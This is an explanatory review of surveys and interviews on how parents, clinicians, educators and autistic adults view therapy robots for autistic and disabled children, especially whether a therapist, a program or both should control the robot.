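Most adults who answer surveys accept robots in children's therapy, provided that a therapist stays involved. Their views on what the therapist should do are less clear, because researchers seldom ask who should choose the robot's responses. When a team in Oregon asked 11 clinicians about control, two said they would trust a fully autonomous robot and five said they would trust one they controlled completely.

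We also can't always infer what people think about operators from their answers about therapists. A mother who rejects a robot "without a therapist" might be happy with one that runs by itself while a therapist sits beside her son.

### Helpers, not replacements

A survey published in 2016 by Coeckelbergh and colleagues, who were connected with the DREAM project, questioned 416 people, including caregivers of autistic children, therapists, teachers and autism specialists. *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* (Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of those respondents approved of using robots in autism therapy and diagnosis, and contrasts this with a European Commission survey of the general public, in which 60% were critical of robots in social settings. Part of the gap may come from the difference in questions, since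 it is easier to approve of a robot that helps a therapist teach waving than of social robots in general.

According to Frenkel and colleagues, many people in this and similar surveys rejected robots as replacements for therapists but were more favourable to robots in a supporting role. Coeckelbergh and colleagues advised against replacing therapists and recommended supervised autonomy, which they expected people to trust more. Opposition to replacing therapists supports keeping them, but it doesn't support choosing supervised autonomy over a robot that the therapist operates, because neither replaces the therapist. The survey also came from a project that was already building a supervised robot.

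*A scale measuring ethical acceptability of Robot Enhanced Therapy for children* describes the other survey, which measured whether people found it ethically acceptable to use robots in autism therapy, to have them interact with children as humans do, and to give them a non-human appearance. Nearly 400 people took part, recruited partly through blogs, Facebook and autism organisations in five countries. Most accepted robots as tools for therapists but opposed using them without a therapist present. Whether a therapist is present is related to, but different from, the question of who chooses what the robot says next.

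Parents were slightly less accepting of robots than people with no involvement in autism, with average scores of 3.95 and 4.19 out of 5. Perhaps the parents were thinking of a particular child. Average scores for human-like interaction were only a little above the midpoint of 3, and many people were undecided. People might therefore be less accepting of a robot that uses a language model to talk like a child's friend than of one that leads an imitation game.

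The average scores may not represent the wider public. Young people, who tended to be more accepting, were overrepresented, as were women, who tended to be less accepting. The two surveys share some authors and may share some respondents, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

### A robot against a tablet

Frenkel and colleagues surveyed 40 autistic adults, 40 professionals such as therapists and educators, and 43 caregivers of autistic people. Everyone watched two three-minute videos filmed from a child's point of view. In one, the humanoid robot Pepper led training for autistic children aged 7 to 12 without intellectual disabilities. The child practised recognising emotions in faces, then played a deliberately frustrating video game while Pepper suggested breathing exercises. In the other video, an animated character on a tablet led the same training.

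A program chose Pepper's behaviour, while a therapist supervised and could intervene from a separate control tablet, for example to have the robot suggest a break. The survey had no question about whether people would have preferred an operator or no supervision. A high rating might therefore reflect approval of the robot, the exercises or the therapist's ability to intervene.

The average acceptance rating was 61.6 out of 100 for the robot and 71.2 for the tablet. Ratings of the robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points, and 59% of people rated it above 60, which the researchers counted as high acceptance. When asked to compare the two directly, 35% preferred the tablet, about 7% rejected both, about 25% preferred the robot and 33% supported both, so more than half were willing to support the robot.

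More people raised concerns about the robot (71%) than about the tablet (46%). The most common concern was the effort of using the device in therapy, which 32% mentioned for the robot and 4% for the tablet. The table shows how often each group raised concerns about the robot.

| Concern about the robot | Autistic adults | Professionals | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 27.5% | 30% | 37% |
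| Effectiveness | 27.5% | 20% | 16% |
| Ethics | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Other | 25% | 12.5% | 16% |

These differences are suggestive at most. The groups are so small that the gap between 20% and 9% on ethics is a difference of four people. The groups' overall acceptance ratings did not differ significantly either. However, the professionals were less willing to use the robot (3.32) than the tablet (3.84), and this gap was larger than in the whole sample.

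Effort isn't a clear reason to prefer either kind of control. An autonomous robot saves the therapist from searching for buttons, but someone may have to set up its cameras and deal with its faults. Usefulness also predicted people's willingness to use the robot much better than ease of use did. Frenkel and colleagues suspect that people saw a reason for a physical robot in the breathing exercise but not in the one about faces, which a screen can show just as well. If so, making the robot more autonomous would do little to make them more willing to use it.

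### What a video leaves out

Frenkel and colleagues consider the lack of a real robot their study's biggest limitation. Meeting a robot in person can change people's opinions of it, and most respondents had probably never met one. Nearly everyone knows how a tablet works, so the online format may have favoured the tablet. An adult who saw a withdrawn child copy Pepper's movements might rate the robot more highly.

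A real session could also lower the rating. Promotional and demonstration videos rarely show much of a misheard answer, a long pause or a child covering their ears, though that is when it matters most who controls the robot. Someone who has watched only three minutes of video has little basis for judging whether a therapist needs to approve every response or only needs a stop button.

People who volunteer for online surveys may also like technology more than others do, although interest in technology was only weakly related to willingness to use the robot. The study didn't include a video of a therapist working without a device, so it can't show how many people would have preferred that to either option.

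### Clinicians on three levels of control

In *Clinician Perspectives on Autonomy and Trust in Robots for Pediatric Interventions*, Helmi, Sloane and colleagues asked clinicians directly about control of robots. Their group at Oregon State University developed GoBot, a robot that encourages children with motor disabilities to move while a harness supports some of their weight. In 2022 they interviewed five physical therapists, four occupational therapists, a speech and language pathologist and a developmental paediatrician. All 11 were curious about robots, but only three had worked with one.

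The interviewer described three robots and asked whether the clinicians would trust them. The clinician would control the first one completely. The second would drive by itself, while the clinician controlled its other interactive features. The third would do everything automatically.

| Robot | Would trust it | Might, after practice or learning more | Would not fully trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
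| Teleoperated | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Semi-autonomous | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fully autonomous | 2 | 1 | 7 |

One clinician did not complete these questions, and the last column seems to include another who was unsure.

Trust was lower when the robot did more by itself, but two clinicians also saw the operator as a source of mistakes. A physical therapist was wary of the teleoperated robot because she "might tell [the robot] to do something dumb" and it would obey. The paediatrician worried about pressing the wrong button, and was one of the two people who would trust the fully autonomous robot.

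Their answers may also reflect their views on driving more than on therapy. One occupational therapist was more concerned about how the robot would move than about how it would reward the child. A robot that rolls towards a child in a harness could run into the child, which a NAO sitting on a table can't do. A clinician might distrust automatic driving but accept automatic praise, or trust a robot to avoid obstacles but not to respond to a crying child.

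Some clinicians also misunderstood the word "autonomous" at first, taking it to mean a person's independence, which their therapy tries to increase. Seven called the semi-autonomous robot autonomous. If a questionnaire asks about "autonomous robots" without describing what the robots do, respondents may interpret the question in quite different ways.

The clinicians agreed more readily on practical matters. They wanted a robot that was simple, durable and friendly to children, and one asked its designers not to overwhelm therapists with options. Helmi and colleagues recommend that clinicians should always be able to override the robot easily, whatever its level of autonomy, and practise with it before using it with children. Both recommendations suit these clinicians, who had doubts about the software and about their own abilities.

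Unlike the experienced operators the Colorado group interviewed, most of the Oregon clinicians had never used a robot, so they could compare the options only in principle.

### Teachers and the rest of the class

For *Educators' Views on Using Humanoid Robots With Autistic Learners in Special Education Settings in England* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues interviewed 31 autism education staff, including teachers, teaching assistants and speech and language therapists. The researchers showed the staff pictures of robots such as NAO and Kaspar but didn't tell them what current robots could do or let them try one. The interviews covered the general idea of a humanoid robot in school, so they don't show which form of control these staff would choose.

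Almost all the educators in Alcorn and colleagues' study were open to using robots, with reservations. They thought a motivating and predictable robot could help pupils get ready to learn, but feared that it might draw them away from other people and activities. Alcorn and colleagues point out that some of this optimism rested on assumptions that still need evidence, such as that skills children learned with a robot would carry over to other settings.

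Both operated and autonomous robots can be predictable, and both raise the fear that a child will prefer the robot to classmates. But a teacher with several other pupils has less time than a therapist to operate a robot or check its proposals, so the practical case for autonomy may be stronger in schools. Surveys that combine teachers' and therapists' answers, like the one by Frenkel and colleagues, can't show whether teachers agree.

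### Parents who want a livelier robot

Some of the most specific requests come from parents whose children had just spent several weeks with a robot. *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* (Rakhymbayeva, Amirova and Sandygulova, 2021) describes 7 to 10 sessions with NAO for each of 11 children at a rehabilitation centre in Kazakhstan. A therapist chose the activities, and a researcher launched them from a computer. Afterwards, five parents and two therapists suggested improvements. Four other parents had no suggestions, and the recordings of the remaining two parents were lost.

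One parent wanted "more live communication", because only children already interested in the robot interacted with it. Another wanted the robot to call children by name and be more active, for example by kicking a ball. Others asked for counting, colours, picture cards, or more songs and poems that speaking children could repeat.

In the first two requests, the parents wanted the robot to react to the child in front of it. This doesn't require autonomy, because an operator can make the robot react. To greet a boy called Dima, a therapist only has to type his name into a stored line and press the button when he comes in. Kicking a ball requires a new movement, which either a person or a program could trigger. "Live communication" requires someone or something to understand the child, and a person in the room can still often do this better than software.

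More autonomy might not help, because a fully autonomous robot that plays a fixed list of songs would disappoint these parents just as much. Researchers could separate the two wishes by showing parents two robots that behave identically, one with an operator and one without, and asking which they would choose. The 2021 interviews included no reported question about control.

The parent interviews in *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* (Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, 2022) don't show whether parents want a human operator. In the study, 16 children aged 5 to 12 had sessions with the robot NAO, some with a parent in the room and some without. A researcher hidden behind a folding screen launched the activities when the therapist asked. The team asked parents about their children's first reactions, any changes they had noticed and the therapy in general, and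 based its account on the ten parents who answered every question.

Nearly all ten parents thought the therapy was worthwhile. One mother heard her son trying to sing one of the robot's songs in the canteen. Another child wanted to know where the robot slept. But one girl was frightened of the robot when she first met it and, according to her parent, still was at the end of the therapy. The parents couldn't easily tell which improvements came from the robot, since the children were staying at the centre for other autism treatment at the same time. They may also have been reluctant to criticise the people who had just worked with their child.

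Amirova and colleagues also summarise research in which parents saw robots more as instructors than as companions or therapists. These parents worried that children might feel abandoned if the robot stopped coming after they had used it for a long time. That worry applies to any robot a child grows fond of, whether or not a human operates it.

### A robot dog that misbehaves

Parents in the Arty project had a more direct influence on who should control the robot. Arty is an experimental four-legged robot from the University of Maryland and George Washington University. In a December University of Maryland article, Ventsias (2026) explains that it occasionally behaves in unexpected ways during a game, which is meant to help autistic children cope when things don't go as planned.

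The idea addresses a problem one parent described. Parents had been advised to disrupt a familiar routine now and then so that a child could practise handling frustration, but this meant the parent had to both cause the frustration and comfort the child. If Arty causes the frustration, the parent can concentrate on helping.

Starting in January 2024, the team worked for 14 months with a clinical psychologist and one family with two children, one of them autistic. The children helped invent the games. One was a contest with Arty to find a hidden object, but clinical feedback suggested that it gave them little practice adapting to change. A parent then mentioned that the family liked obstacle courses. The children built one and told Arty where to go, while researchers used a controller to make it follow their commands and deliberately added surprises.

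Children sometimes realised that adults were influencing Arty and became frustrated with the adults instead of the robot. This undermined the reason for using a robot, because a person was once again causing the frustration. The researchers began to consider less noticeable controls and how much Arty should do by itself.

Hiding the controls better would bring back the problem of the secret operator. An autonomous robot would avoid that problem, and Arty can already detect some facial cues linked to emotion. In a demonstration, it lay down in response to signs of sadness and moved from side to side for happier expressions. But the caregivers didn't want AI to decide how much frustration to introduce, which depends on the child and what kind of day the child is having.

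The team is now moving towards a hybrid in which Arty performs some activities and parents keep the important decisions. A parent could, for example, set a limit before the game, such as two small surprises, or none after a bad day at school, and Arty could choose when they happen. No adult would then need to steer the robot secretly during play. The parent would still need a way to stop Arty, because a child who seemed calm at the start may not stay calm.

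This evidence comes from one family that took part in dozens of meetings, and the team did not measure whether Arty helped. The team next plans to work with about a dozen autistic children aged 6 to 8 and their parents. The caregivers' answer is still more useful than a general approval rating, because they addressed a specific decision and gave a reason why a person should make it.

### Autistic adults

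Autistic adults know what it is like to be an autistic child, and some have had therapy that they disliked. Of the studies described here, only the one by Frenkel and colleagues reports autistic adults' views separately. These adults accepted the robot about as much as professionals and caregivers did, but they mentioned ethical concerns and doubts about effectiveness more often.

The autistic adults reported the greatest interest in technology of the three groups, so a general dislike of it is unlikely to explain their doubts. However, only 23% of them had used assistive technology designed for autism, compared with about half of the professionals and caregivers. Some of their doubts may come from having less experience with such technology, or from knowing better how the training feels to the person receiving it.

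The survey put all ethical concerns into one category, so it can't show whether people were worried about control, attachment to the robot or the aims of the training. On the aims, Hernisa Kacorri, one of Arty's researchers, told Ventsias that autistic advocates, families and researchers have long struggled with the difference between helping autistic children navigate the world and trying to "fix" them. An autistic adult who objects to training children to make eye contact will object whether a therapist or a program gives the prompts.

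The survey took 30 minutes and was about training for children without intellectual disabilities. The people who answered it may therefore have little in common with a child who doesn't speak and needs constant support. Researchers would have to ask a wider range of autistic adults specifically about operators, supervision and robots that act alone.

### What children show without being asked

The largest gap in the evidence is what children themselves think. Researchers often rely on adults because a child is young, has limited language or can't answer an interviewer's questions. In the two studies from Kazakhstan, 8 of 11 children in one and 11 of 16 in the other were non-verbal.

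Children can still make their preferences clear. In the 2021 study, three boys who were sensitive to sound objected to the robot's dances, and two other children refused the exercises about emotions. Others wanted little except songs and dances. The therapist changed the activities in response and could end a session when a child lost interest. Being able to refuse an activity gives a child some control over the robot, even if an adult operates it.

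The children were also slightly more engaged in sessions made up mostly of familiar activities, scoring 3.11 out of 5 compared with 2.94 in the others. They looked at the robot about 75% of the time in familiar sessions and 66% in unfamiliar ones. Familiarity may not be the cause, because the therapist had gradually dropped the activities each child disliked. But the results are a reason for caution about the parents' requests for a livelier robot, since a child who enjoys hearing their name may still want the same song in the same order.

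None of these studies asked children whether a person or a program should control the robot. The siblings who played with Arty came closest to giving an opinion when they blamed the adults for its behaviour. In other research, some children thought a robot was less intelligent after learning about its operator. Neither reaction shows which kind of control a child would prefer. Researchers could let each child try a robot under each kind of control, then choose a picture of the one they want for the next session. Children who don't speak could also take part, though they might choose a robot because they prefer its song.

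### Where the groups differ

The adults mostly agree that a robot should assist people and not replace them. All 11 clinicians in Oregon said they would be more comfortable with a robot if a parent was in the room, but in the sessions that Amirova and colleagues studied, a parent's presence suited some children better than others. The 11 non-verbal children were more engaged when a parent was there, while the five who spoke said about 15 words in a session with a parent and 51 without. One parent pushed a child to interact with the robot at the first meeting, and the child was scared and unwilling afterwards.

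Parents may also trust machines more readily than clinicians do. Helmi and colleagues cite research that found this with exoskeletons, which are powered frames that help a child walk. Parents also tended to overestimate how reliable the devices were. A talking robot is a different kind of machine, and Arty's caregivers were cautious about AI. Still, trusting a robot too much is a particular risk at home, where no clinician is watching.

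A badly designed robot also affects clinicians and parents differently. A therapist who finds a robot awkward can stop using it and see the next child. A parent has to comfort the child that evening, but may also have no other help while waiting for an appointment. A clinician could reasonably ask for full control over a robot in the clinic, while a parent might want one at home that needs less attention. Combining their views into a single vote on autonomy would hide these different needs.

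### After using a robot

People who have used robots tend to accept them more. In the survey in *A scale measuring ethical acceptability of Robot Enhanced Therapy for children*, respondents with specific experience of robots rated the use of robots in autism therapy 4.40 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 among those with none. Respondents with experience were also more accepting of human-like interaction and non-human appearance.

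This doesn't show that using a robot changed their minds. People who like robots are more likely to seek them out, and therapists who tried one and gave up may not answer a survey about them. To show that, a study would have to survey the same people before and after they used a robot, including those who stopped.

The interviews hint that experience may make people more comfortable with having a robot in the session without making them willing to let it run the session. One physical therapist in Oregon had expected some children to be afraid of the robot, but found that this was not a problem. Two other clinicians said they could trust a semi-autonomous robot once they had learned to use it and practised. But only one of the three clinicians with experience of robots would trust a fully autonomous one.

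Frenkel and colleagues warn that novelty may raise acceptance at first, and that interest can drop if the robot doesn't fit into daily routines. A therapist might welcome an operated robot in the first week but be tired of typing its lines by the tenth. Another might grow happier with a supervised robot because they have come to rely on it too much, and this would appear in a survey as growing acceptance.
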